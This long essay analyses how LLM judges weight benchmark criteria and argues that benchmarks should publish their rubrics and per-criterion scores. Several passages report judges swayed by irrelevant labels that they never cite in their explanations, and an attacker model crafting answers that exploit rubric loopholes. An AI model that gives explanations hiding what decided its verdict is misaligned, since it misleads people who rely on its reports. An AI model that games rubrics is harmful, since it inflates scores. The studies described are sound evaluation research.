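Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, analyzed individual comparisons rather than model averages. Four judges compared answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts on the same five criteria and gave an overall verdict in the same reply. The researchers ran the regression above and a second version that adds squares and products of the criterion scores. The products let the regression capture rules such as counting style only when an answer is correct.

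| Judge | Linear R² | R² with squares and products | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

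Rules involving squares and products explain only 2 to 4 more points. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply their rubric as instructed.

The regression may leave variance in the better judges' verdicts unexplained because those judges are following the prompt, which tells them to consider how much each criterion should count for each task. A judge that does this will give correctness a large weight for a maths problem and style a large weight for a poem, but the regression fits a single set of weights to all 500 prompts. Suppose half the verdicts depend only on correctness and half only on style, and the two scores are unrelated. The best single set of weights is then one half for each, which explains only 50% of the variance even though the judge did exactly what the prompt asked.

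That could easily account for GPT-4o-mini's 26%, but not for the results from DeepSeek without reasoning. Even in an extreme case, where five unrelated criteria each decide a fifth of the prompts, the unexplained share would be 80%.

Formatting failures don't explain this either. The software recorded a tie when it couldn't find a verdict in a reply, which happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's criterion scores without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. But if 15% of the criterion scores were missing and the overall verdict followed the rest perfectly, only about 15% of the variance would be unexplained. DeepSeek's overall verdicts, at least without reasoning, seem to have had little to do with the criterion scores it had just given.

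### When five criteria measure one thing

The 2025 study also found that scores on different criteria rise and fall together. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. This pattern is called factor collapse, because the scores move so closely together that supposedly different criteria measure one thing. It makes implicit weights almost impossible to infer. If correctness and style always agree, a weight of 0.8 on correctness and 0.1 on style predicts nearly the same verdicts as the reverse.

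The judges may be unable to tell the criteria apart, or the models may differ in general ability. The models behind these correlations again included OPT-125M and GPT-4, which any competent judge would rank in the same order on almost every criterion.

Sunkavalli's essay-marking study suggests how much general ability can contribute to the correlation between different competencies. The raw correlation ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge, but averaged 0.26 after the adjustments described earlier. Trained people marking English essays had raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, so a high raw correlation alone isn't evidence of a faulty judge.

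Individual comparisons are more informative here than model averages. Feuer and colleagues (2024) ran a factor analysis on 12,000 of GPT-4o's comparisons to find how many separate qualities its five criterion scores measured. Three factors explained 64% of the variance. One combined correctness, completeness and style in roughly equal parts, another depended mainly on correctness, and the third was almost entirely conciseness. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style, but about −0.03 between correctness and conciseness. GPT-4o therefore nearly merged correctness, completeness and style, but kept conciseness separate.

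A halo effect can also make scores move together when the judge gives them all in one reply. In 2025, Feuer and colleagues tested this by having the judge score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The raw scores changed a lot, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. They take this as evidence that joint scoring didn't cause the problems they found.

The stable order only weakly supports that conclusion. When models differ widely in ability, their order should stay the same even if the judge's individual marks are badly distorted. The change in raw scores suggests that a criterion's mark does depend on whether the judge scores other criteria at the same time. A better test would repeat the regression with the separately collected scores.

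### What Elo ratings conceal

Arena-Hard turns the verdicts into ratings with the Bradley–Terry method. When Feuer and colleagues ran their regression on these ratings, the linear model had an R² of 0.998 and the version with squared and product terms reached 1.000. They argue that Elo-style aggregation hides the judges' inconsistency behind a ranking that looks stable.

Averaging can produce most of this effect. Suppose the criterion scores explain 10% of the variance in individual verdicts and random error accounts for the other 90%. Averaging over 500 prompts divides the error variance by 500. If a quarter of the variance in criterion scores comes from differences between models, the criterion averages will explain about 93% of the variance in the models' average verdicts.

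The small number of models can account for the rest of the close fit. Each group in the study had about a dozen models at most, with one rating each. A regression with five criteria would explain nearly half the variance in a dozen random numbers. Adding squares and products brings it to 21 coefficients, more than there are models, which guarantees a perfect fit. The 0.998 is therefore poor evidence about the Bradley–Terry method in particular.

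Feuer and colleagues are still right that the ranking conceals something. Averaging is meant to remove random error, but it also hides how much there was, so a judge that mostly ignores its criteria can produce as smooth a ranking as one that follows them. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference that isn't in the rubric. If a judge favors a cheerful tone, for example, every model with that tone gets a higher rating. Arena-Hard's confidence intervals don't reveal such a preference, because they come from resampling the same judge's verdicts.

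### Scoring the criteria apart from the verdict

An experiment has to collect each criterion score in its own call, apart from the overall verdict, to separate how much a judge weighs a criterion from its general impression of the answer. It should also analyse pairs of answers to the same prompt, since averages for each model don't show which quality decided each comparison.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges for an overall preference on 50,013 pairs of answers. In separate calls, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy or empathy. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and discarded judgments that changed. The judges included recent models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

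Judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout answers. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and the 18 with consistent readings all found the other one more insightful. The judges apparently detected the same differences but weighted them differently.

The 85.9% figure overstates agreement because it includes only comparisons where both judges gave consistent readings, about 22% of the total. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement fell to 69.5%. Even with the filter, when judges disagreed overall, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Some disagreements that look like differences in weighting are therefore about which answer is correct.

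Cao and colleagues then fitted weights for each judge with a logistic regression, which is the equivalent of the earlier equation when the judge chooses between two answers. Each judge's weights were much the same in both halves of the data (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99). But the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61, compared with 0.94 in a simulation where every judge had identical weights.

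The gap might have arisen because the judges read the attributes differently. To check, the researchers replaced each judge's readings with the majority's and refitted the weights. The average correlation was 0.58, so the differences remained. With these shared readings, Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction-following above correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

This is much stronger evidence of implicit weights than either Feuer paper provides, although it concerns the judges' general preferences more than how they handle a benchmark's rubric. The weight on any single attribute is less certain than the overall pattern, because many of the 87 attributes overlap. For instance, depth, detail level and elaboration are listed separately.

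Unreliable scores can distort the weights as well. In the simplest case, random error multiplies a fitted weight by the score's reliability, so a criterion with a reliability of 0.4 appears to have 40% of its true weight. On one dataset, Choi and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence and 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity. A regression on such scores could assign helpfulness a larger weight than coherence even if the judge weighs them equally.

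A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 served as a judge in both the 2025 study and *JudgeProfile*. In the 2025 study, a linear model using five scores from a single reply achieved an R² of 0.07 to 0.26. The weights in *JudgeProfile* predicted 82.4% of the judge's choices, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.42 if the two answers win about equally often. R² can therefore look low even when the predictions are fairly good. The two results are only loosely comparable because *JudgeProfile* used many more attributes and left out ties, but this judge's choices probably follow more of a pattern than the earlier result suggested.

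Cao and colleagues also tested whether a rubric can change a judge's weights. For each dataset, they found the six attributes that best predicted its reference labels, which record the better answer according to people, another AI or the benchmark. They named those six as criteria in a rubric for four judges. All four agreed with the labels more often. Three judges' weights moved towards those that best fit the labels, but Qwen3.5-4B's moved away from them. The attribute readings also predicted all four judges' verdicts less well. Naming a criterion evidently affects the verdict, but it doesn't reliably give the criterion the weight the rubric's author wants.

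A benchmark designer can instead set the weights outside the judge. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare the criteria two at a time and decide which matters more for the given prompt, then calculates numerical weights from the results. It doesn't ask for all the weights at once, partly because earlier research found anchoring, in which one judgment in a reply shifts the others towards it.

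### What judges' explanations leave out

Learning a judge's weights from its explanation would take far less effort than fitting a regression, but this works only if the explanation includes what affected the verdict.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this by adding labels that should have been irrelevant. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, at temperature zero. The prompt labeled one text as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, or one as written by a person and the other by an LLM. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

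| Judge and texts | Labels | First text chosen when it has the first label | First text chosen when it has the second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 2025 / 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 2025 / 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert / unknown source | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, stories | Person / LLM | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | Person / LLM | 83% | 61% |

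Some of the other shifts were small enough to be chance, such as Gemini's 4-point shift on the dates of stories. No explanation in any condition gave the label as a reason. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Someone who counted those words to estimate a judge's weights would attribute verdicts to clarity that were actually due to the date.

An answer's date can be a fair consideration, since a medical answer from 1950 is probably out of date. A judge that relied on the date for that reason could have said so.

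The output format may have made the explanations less faithful. The judges had to choose before giving a brief reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. Arena-Hard's judge gives its explanation before its verdict, and its explanations may be more faithful, but Marioriyad and colleagues didn't test that order. Arena-Hard also doesn't tell the judge who wrote an answer or when, so these labels can't affect its ranking.

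The same method would work for influences that do appear in benchmarks. A researcher could add headings to one answer in each pair, find the verdicts that change, and count how many of the new explanations mention the layout.

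## Why the choice of weights decides the winner, and what benchmarks should disclose

Suppose a benchmark scores three models from 0 to 10 on four criteria, with these invented results:

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Structure | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Model A writes short, accurate answers that leave things out. Model B writes long, thorough, well-organised answers but makes more mistakes. Model C comes second on every criterion.

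To rank the models, the benchmark has to turn each row into one number. The simplest method is a weighted sum,

$$S_m = \sum_k w_k\, s_{mk}$$

where *s* is model *m*'s score on criterion *k* and *w* is that criterion's weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. If every criterion has a weight of a quarter, C wins with 7.5, ahead of A with 7.25 and B with 7.0, although C isn't the best at anything. Other weights make A or B the winner.

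### How one weight changes the winner

Let brevity have weight *w*, and let the other three criteria share the rest equally. On those three criteria A averages 20/3, B averages 25/3 and C averages 8, so the totals are

$$S_A = \tfrac{20}{3}(1-w) + 9w \qquad S_B = \tfrac{25}{3}(1-w) + 3w \qquad S_C = 8(1-w) + 6w$$

To find where A overtakes C, compare their leads. C is ahead by 4/3 on the average of the other criteria, and A is ahead by 3 on brevity. The totals are equal when the two leads cancel:

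$$\tfrac{4}{3}(1-w) = 3w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \tfrac{4}{13} \approx 0.31$$

If brevity counts for more than that, A wins. The same calculation gives thresholds of 0.10 between B and C and about 0.22 between A and B.

| Weight on brevity | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.78 | 8.07 | 7.90 | B, C, A |
| 0.15 | 7.02 | 7.53 | 7.70 | C, B, A |
| 0.25 | 7.25 | 7.00 | 7.50 | C, A, B |
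| 0.40 | 7.60 | 6.20 | 7.20 | A, C, B |

B ranks first in the top row and last in the bottom row, and A does the reverse, even though the answers and scores don't change.

For any two models where one is ahead on brevity and the other is ahead on the rest, the threshold is

$$w^* = \frac{d_{\text{rest}}}{d_{\text{rest}} + d_{\text{brevity}}}$$

where each *d* is the size of the lead. B leads C by only a third of a point on the other criteria and trails by 3 on brevity, so a weight of 0.10 is enough to cancel B's lead.

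A reader can use these thresholds without settling on an exact weight. Someone who thinks brevity should count for between 10% and 30% can choose C, but someone whose range is 20% to 40% has to think harder about how much brevity matters.

A judge that returns a single label has no *w* to set, so the weighted sum simplifies how the label is produced. But a new rubric that makes brevity count more toward the judge's label should affect these three models much as a higher *w* would.

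### When no weighting can reverse two models

Some pairs of models keep their order whatever the weights. Suppose a fourth model, D, scores 8, 6, 4 and 7 on the same four criteria. A scores at least as high as D on all of them and higher on three, which means that A dominates D. The gap between their totals is

$$S_A - S_D = 1\,w_{\text{accuracy}} + 0\,w_{\text{completeness}} + 1\,w_{\text{structure}} + 2\,w_{\text{brevity}}$$

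No term can be negative, so D can never finish ahead. At best it can tie, if completeness has all the weight.

If each of two models leads on at least one criterion, putting nearly all the weight on a criterion where one model leads will rank that model first. A benchmark can therefore describe one model as better than another regardless of weights only if that model dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one.

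A model can also be undominated and still have no chance of first place. Suppose model E scores 8, 7, 6 and 7. It can beat A if structure counts for enough, B if accuracy does, and C if brevity does. But the average of A's and C's scores is 8.5, 7, 6.5 and 7.5, which is at least as high as E's on every criterion. E's total therefore can't exceed the average of A's and C's totals, and one of those two must be at or above their average. (If E matches the average because only completeness counts, C is ahead of it anyway.)

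Dominance is probably common between a leading model and a much weaker one. It is harder to establish between close rivals, where a lead of a tenth of a point may be noise. A halo effect can also make one model appear to dominate another.

### What other fields have learned about weights

Economists and statisticians faced this problem long before LLM judges existed. They call a number that combines several measures a composite indicator, and use such numbers, for example, to rank countries by well-being or technological progress. The standard manual, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), describes many ways to set weights, from statistical models to panels of experts, and concludes that weights are "essentially value judgements" whatever the method.

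Equal weights are also a value judgement, because they treat every criterion as equally important. They also make the result depend on how the designer divides up the criteria. Suppose the benchmark replaces brevity with two criteria, "concise" and "free of padding", and each model gets its old brevity score on both. With five equal weights, A scores 7.6, C scores 7.2 and B scores 6.2. C loses first place to A because brevity now counts for 40% of the score instead of 25%. The handbook calls this double counting. It also warns against automatically reducing the weights of correlated measures, because they may still describe different things.

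A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness at a fixed rate. Under equal weights, one extra point for structure cancels one lost point for accuracy, even if the answer is already well organised and badly wrong. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, penalises low scores more. B then beats C only if brevity's weight is below about 0.05, half the earlier threshold, because B's 3 for brevity lowers its total more. A wins only if that weight is above about 0.34. So if a benchmark publishes its weights but not its formula, readers can't always work out the winner.

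Stated weights can also mislead about which criterion matters most. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and brevity 0.4, but every model scores between 8.9 and 9.1 for accuracy and between 3 and 9 for brevity. Accuracy can separate two models by at most 0.12 points, while brevity can separate them by up to 2.4, so brevity decides the ranking despite its lower weight. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) proposes a way to calculate this gap between intended and actual importance. In most of the cases it analyses, no set of weights would give every measure the importance its designers wanted.

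Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, calculated how far weights alone can move a ranking. They used the OECD's Better Life Index, which scores 36 countries on eleven aspects of life and lets website visitors weight each aspect from 0 to 5. For each country, they used a computer to search for the weights that would rank it as high as possible. In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first.

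- Poland was 26th under equal weights. It came first with a weight of 4 on safety, 2 on education and nothing on the rest.
- Germany rose from 12th to first with a mix of six weights, though its lead was only 0.01 on a ten-point scale.
- Austria could reach second but never first, like model E. Some weights put it ahead of Switzerland, but other countries then overtook it.
- Chile, which is relatively weak on every aspect, could only rise from 34th to 21st.

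Few people would accept a definition of a good life that covers only safety and education, so reasonable people would disagree less than the 19 winners imply. Lorenz and colleagues suggest setting a minimum weight for every aspect. A model benchmark with per-criterion scores could use the same method to report each model's best and worst possible ranks under weights someone might actually choose.

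*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) found that even a marginal adjustment to two weights changed the ranking in an index of countries' progress in AI. It proposes trying many sets of weights that keep the index's original order of importance, and reporting how often each country lands in each position. For models A, B and C, if every brevity weight between 0.10 and 0.40 is equally plausible, C wins in 69% of cases and A in 31%, which is more informative than reporting only that C is first.

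Although nobody can choose weights objectively, the OECD handbook accepts composite indicators as long as the whole process is transparent and the designers state their objectives at the start.

### The argument for disclosure

The same condition makes sense for model rankings. The argument has three premises:

1. A model's rank can depend on the benchmark's objective, meaning which qualities it rewards and how much.
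2. Readers have different objectives.
3. Someone who doesn't know a benchmark's objective can't tell whether its ranking fits their own.

If these are true, maintainers who want people to choose models by their ranking should publish its objective.

The invented scores show that a model's rank can depend on the objective, but they don't show how often it does. The objective probably matters most among the leading models, because their scores are often close, and many buyers are choosing between those models.

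**Readers' objectives differ.** Someone building a voice assistant needs short answers because users have to listen to them. A lawyer researching a case would rather read an extra page than miss a precedent. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from this difference and describes a method for building tests around each organisation's own goals. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a hiring tool. One company may want it to miss as few strong candidates as possible, while another may care more about filtering out weak ones.

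The argument requires only that readers make different trade-offs between qualities, though nearly everyone wants answers to be correct and clear. All the readers of the invented table could agree that accuracy, completeness, structure and brevity are good and still need different models.

**An unknown objective makes a ranking hard to apply.** This premise is the easiest to dispute, because people have found Chatbot Arena's ranking useful for years even though its voters have no rubric. But its readers know that the ranking reflects which answers visitors preferred, and they can decide how much they resemble those visitors. When an LLM judge uses a secret rubric, readers don't know what its ranking reflects, so they can't tell how well it applies to them.

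A ranking with a secret rubric would still be some evidence of which models are better. A model in first place is probably better than one in fiftieth for most purposes, because a model that does badly on one criterion tends to do badly on others. A reader can therefore use the ranking to rule out weak models, but has no basis for trusting the order of the top five.

Publishing the rubric doesn't fully reveal the objective, because the judge's implicit weights may not match the rubric. But outsiders need the exact prompt to run the judge themselves, measure what it rewards, and see which models change rank when one criterion is changed. Publishing the prompt takes almost no effort, since it already exists as a text file.

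### What to publish

A useful disclosure has seven parts.

| Item | What to include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Every word the judge receives, including any reference answer | A paraphrase can produce different verdicts |
| Criteria and definitions | What each quality means and when it applies | "Clear" may refer to the argument or to the bullet points |
| Weights | The numbers and the formula, or a statement that the judge decides | They can determine which model wins |
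| Judge version | The dated version, the provider and the settings | A model can change while its name stays the same |
| Output format | The labels or scale, and whether reasoning comes first | Asking for a bare label can produce many more ties |
| Tie rule | How the two answer orders combine, what a tie is worth, and any adjustment for style | The same verdicts can produce different scores |
| Changes over time | A version number, the date, the reason and the effect on ranks | A model can move without any change in its answers |

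For the invented benchmark, a disclosure short enough to sit beside the ranking might read:

> Under rubric 2.1, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, structure and brevity, which means leaving out words the user doesn't need. The total is a weighted sum in which each criterion counts for 25%. Models with equal totals share a rank. Version 2.0 gave brevity 5% and split the rest equally. With the same scores, model B would have ranked first under version 2.0, but model C ranks first now.

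The notice can link to the full prompt and the judge's version and settings. Its last two sentences are the most useful to a returning reader, who might otherwise assume that C had improved.

Benchmarks should identify the judge's version more precisely than they usually do. In May and August 2026, Yorke ran GPT-4.1 under a general name that OpenAI could point to a newer version, so a change in the model may explain some of the difference between those runs. A benchmark that publishes only "judged by GPT-4.1" leaves readers with the same uncertainty. Benchmarks should also publish the result of an unchanged repeat run, as Yorke recommends, so readers can tell a real change from noise.

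A record of changes matters even if the maintainers test each new rubric before using it. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that an edited rubric can pass validation on one set of prompts and still shift verdicts on others. If the old and new wording are both public, someone who uses models for a different kind of task can check for such a shift.

### What benchmarks publish now

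MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard all publish their judge prompts and document how verdicts become scores. They are less clear about weights, since a reader has to study the prompts to notice that the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

Even good documentation doesn't always prevent confusion. Arena-Hard's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge setup and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. But in the version of the code Yorke used, GPT-4.1 was the default judge. Someone who ran that code without changing the settings would get a valid Arena-Hard score, but not from the official judge. Scores from the two judges shouldn't appear in the same table without a note.

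Reporting on AI benchmarks in general is much patchier. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting for reproducing them, such as the prompt template, the temperature or the maximum answer length. For the typical benchmark, the available documentation filled only 10.7% of the fields in the paper's reporting scheme.

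Those settings describe how the tested model produced its answers, so the 96.5% doesn't measure how many benchmarks don't publish their judge prompts. Some gaps may also come from the databases that collected the results. But people who leave out the tested model's temperature probably aren't careful about reporting the judge's either.

Missing details make conflicting scores hard to explain. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts, judges or scoring rules could explain such a gap, but readers can't tell unless the organisations disclose which ones they used.

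Reuel and colleagues also warn that earlier reporting schemes often asked people to fill in long forms by hand, and that few did. Their system collects what it can automatically and accepts incomplete records. The seven items above should be easier to supply than most, because the benchmark's software already needs nearly all of them to run. That software could save them to a file each time it produces a ranking.

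### What official guidance recommends

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to automated benchmarks. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". The guide covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST took public comments on it until the end of March.

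The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in July 2026. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network wrote its guidance for outside organisations that test AI models, and several of its recommendations match the list above:

- Decide what the test should measure before running it, define that quality precisely, and refer to the purpose in the report.
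- If the quality has several parts, measure them separately or make sure they don't distort one another.
- Use the same rubric and the same grader for every model in a comparison.
- When revising a rubric, record what changed, why, and how the results changed.
- Number each version of the test, so that every result has a known origin.
- Keep the judge's full logs, along with the model version, the provider, the prompt templates and the scoring settings.
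- Document the metric and the method for combining scores.

The guidance also recommends checking the judge against human judgments on a representative sample and suggests considering more than one judge or rubric.

Most of this guidance concerns what evaluators should record, so an organisation could follow nearly all of it and still publish only a ranking, a statement of purpose and a version number. The network says that a record of revisions lets others assess whether a test was fair, but they can do so only if they can read the record. Evaluators who follow the guidance will already have the information, so publishing the rubric is a small further step.

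### Whether a public rubric invites gaming

The main argument for secrecy is that developers will exploit whatever they can read. Suppose a rubric rewards "acknowledging uncertainty". A developer could train a model to open every answer with a line of doubt, even when it has no reason to doubt the answer, which would raise its score but make its answers worse.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) tested how easily a rubric can be exploited this way. For each criterion, an attacker model read the text and made 500 attempts to write an answer that would score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. A second model judged the answers from 0 to 10. An attempt counted as an exploit if the answer scored at least 7 and a third model, which couldn't see the judge's scores, found that it violated the criterion's intent.

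The attacker succeeded in 46.4% of attempts. Roy and colleagues then had a model rewrite the criteria to close the loopholes. It could add a list of things not to reward, cap the score of answers with a particular fault, or replace a vague quality with something the judge can observe. In their example of a shop's chatbot, a judge using a rubric for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give high marks to a fluent reply that promises 60 days to return a laptop when the policy allows 30. A rewritten criterion could cap the score of any reply that contradicts the policy.

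| Rubric | Successful exploits | Agreement between judges (α) | Match with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Rewritten, with a limit on lost agreement | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Rewritten without that limit | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The α column shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The first rewrite removed more than a fifth of the exploits with almost no downside. The attacker could also read the rewritten criteria, so the improvement didn't depend on hiding them.

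An exploit rate of 36% is still high, though the exact figures are uncertain. Three people checked a sample of the exploits that the third model had identified, and a majority of them agreed with only 72.7%. If that share applies throughout, the rates before and after the first rewrite would be closer to 34% and 26%. However, the third model may have missed some exploits, and a stronger attacker might have found more.

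These results show that public criteria can be exploited. The experiment had no attacker working without the rubric, so it didn't measure how much keeping the criteria secret would help. There are reasons to expect that secrecy would help less than its supporters hope.

One problem with keeping a rubric secret is that developers can guess much of it. Almost every rubric rewards accuracy, relevance and some form of clarity, and a developer who submits several versions of a model can learn the rest from the scores. Keeping AlpacaEval's prompt secret, for example, wouldn't have hidden its judge's preference for long answers.

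Vague criteria don't reliably protect a rubric either. Roy and colleagues think their original criteria were easy to exploit partly because specific wording gives an attacker a precise target. But they tested two rubrics from other methods whose criteria they describe as generic, and the attacker succeeded against one in 33.0% of attempts and against the other in 51.7%, the highest rate in the study.

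A secret rubric can also reach one developer through a former employee or a leaked file, giving that developer an advantage that no reader can detect. A public rubric gives every developer the same information.

Some of what looks like gaming is what the benchmark's designers want. If a rubric rewards brevity and developers make their models briefer without losing anything useful, readers who want brief answers benefit. Readers who want detail can see from the rubric that the ranking doesn't reflect their preferences.

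### Hiding the prompts instead

A benchmark can keep its test prompts private and still publish its rubric. The two kinds of secrecy protect against different things.

| What is public | What a developer can do | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric and prompts | Prepare a winning answer to each prompt | What the ranking rewards, and on which tasks |
| Rubric only | Train general habits that the criteria reward | What the ranking rewards, but not the exact tasks |
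| Prompts only | Prepare answers and guess the criteria | The tasks, but not what the ranking rewards |
| Neither | Guess the criteria and learn from past scores | Little beyond the order of the models |

For an LLM judge, publishing only the rubric seems the best of the four options. The attacker in *PReMISE* could tailor each answer to a known prompt and a single criterion. A developer who hasn't seen the prompts has to train a habit that works on any question and under all the criteria together, which is harder and more likely to involve real improvement. The developer could still game the rubric with a habit that works on any prompt, such as opening with a line of doubt, so the maintainers also need to rewrite criteria that reward empty gestures.

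NIST (2026) is applying a similar idea in its AI Technology Evaluation programme. Outside organisations supply datasets that nobody else can see, developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment with common metrics. The public leaderboard will list the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each model. The programme began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, so it is too early to tell whether the approach works at scale. Its plan doesn't mention LLM judges.

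When a benchmark hides its prompts, readers can't check whether the tasks resemble their own, and outsiders can't find badly written questions. Many benchmarks also test commercial models through the developer's own servers, so the developer receives every prompt during the first test. NIST's closed environment avoids this, but only for developers willing to hand over a model. Other benchmarks can replace their prompts regularly and publish the old ones, which gives readers examples of the tasks and lets researchers check past verdicts.

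If each prompt has its own checklist, that checklist should stay private for as long as the prompt does. A checklist that awards a point for opening a browser to find the hotel's login page is in effect an answer key. The benchmark can still disclose its general rules, including how many points a typical item is worth, whether bad advice loses points, and how answer length affects the total.

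## Publishing a score for each criterion

Readers need each model's score on each criterion to work out how a benchmark's ranking would change under different weights. If they have only the rubric and weights, they can tell what the ranking rewards but can't recompute it. With the scores, a developer building a voice assistant could raise the weight on brevity and recompute the ranking in a spreadsheet. The developer could also see the trade-off, for example that the briefest model is eight points less accurate than the leader.

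Per-criterion scores also help people check the judge for faults that are hard to find in an aggregate score. If nearly every answer gets full marks for clarity, the definition of clarity probably needs work. If the judge favours models from its own developer, researchers can find out whether it does so on every criterion or only on some.

### Three ratings instead of one

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) proposed an early version of this idea, the Multi-Elo Rating System, after finding that judges often penalized factual errors less than short answers or bad grammar.

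Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, and corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed its instructions. Six versions were about 100 words long. One was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had several minor errors, one had several major errors, and two had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. The other six had the same features at about 50 words. For a question about coping with stress, a version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day. They treated each version as a separate model and compared every pair on every question in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons.

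GPT-4 first gave one verdict per comparison, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. It then judged the same pairs again in three separate calls, one for each criterion:

- accuracy, meaning correct facts and consistent logic;
- helpfulness, meaning relevance and depth;
- language, meaning clarity, coherence, grammar, syntax and tone.

Each model has one Elo rating per criterion, and only verdicts on that criterion change it:

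$$R'_{A,c} = R_{A,c} + 32\,(S_{A,c} - E_{A,c})$$

Here *R* is model A's rating on criterion *c*, *S* is its result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), and *E* is the result its current rating predicts. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, so each has an expected result of 0.5. If A wins on language and loses on accuracy, its language rating rises to 1016 and its accuracy rating falls to 984. Because Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times, shuffling the games each time.

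These are GPT-4's ratings for five of the twelve versions:

| Version | Single rating | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1482 | 1200 | 1384 | 1415 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 1009 | 1199 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1206 | 993 | 1248 | 1200 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 861 | 794 | 926 | 995 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 771 | 1018 | 908 | 560 |

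The long answers with several minor errors are 110 points ahead of the short correct ones on the single rating, so they should win about 65% of the time. The order reverses on accuracy, where the short correct answers should win about 72% of the time. The two have almost identical language ratings, so the long answers' advantage probably comes from helpfulness, which includes depth.

The last two rows are more worrying because GPT-4, when asked for a single verdict, rated answers with several major factual errors above answers whose only planted fault was bad grammar. Someone who wanted reliable advice would have chosen the wrong model from that rating. The accuracy rating puts the ungrammatical answers 224 points ahead, so it would have led them to the right one.

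The separate accuracy rating still isn't a pure measure of accuracy. The ungrammatical answers rate 182 points below the correct ones, although neither version has planted factual errors. Bad grammar can make a claim hard to follow, which might justify part of that gap, but GPT-4 probably also marked the answers down on accuracy because of their language.

Separate ratings didn't help much when the judges were crowd workers. Their accuracy ratings were 955 for short answers with major errors and 963 for short correct answers. Wu and Aji conclude that the workers weren't checking facts thoroughly, and a separate question about accuracy doesn't change that.

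The experiment is small and its judges are from 2023. Real models also don't have one planted fault each, so their ratings on different criteria are likely to be more alike than the ones in this experiment.

### Benchmarks that report by criterion

Some later benchmarks do report scores for more than one quality. HELM Instruct published separate scores for five criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench sorts its clinicians' criteria into five groups called axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. It reports a score for each axis as well as an overall score, so a hospital that cares most about correct facts can compare models on accuracy alone.

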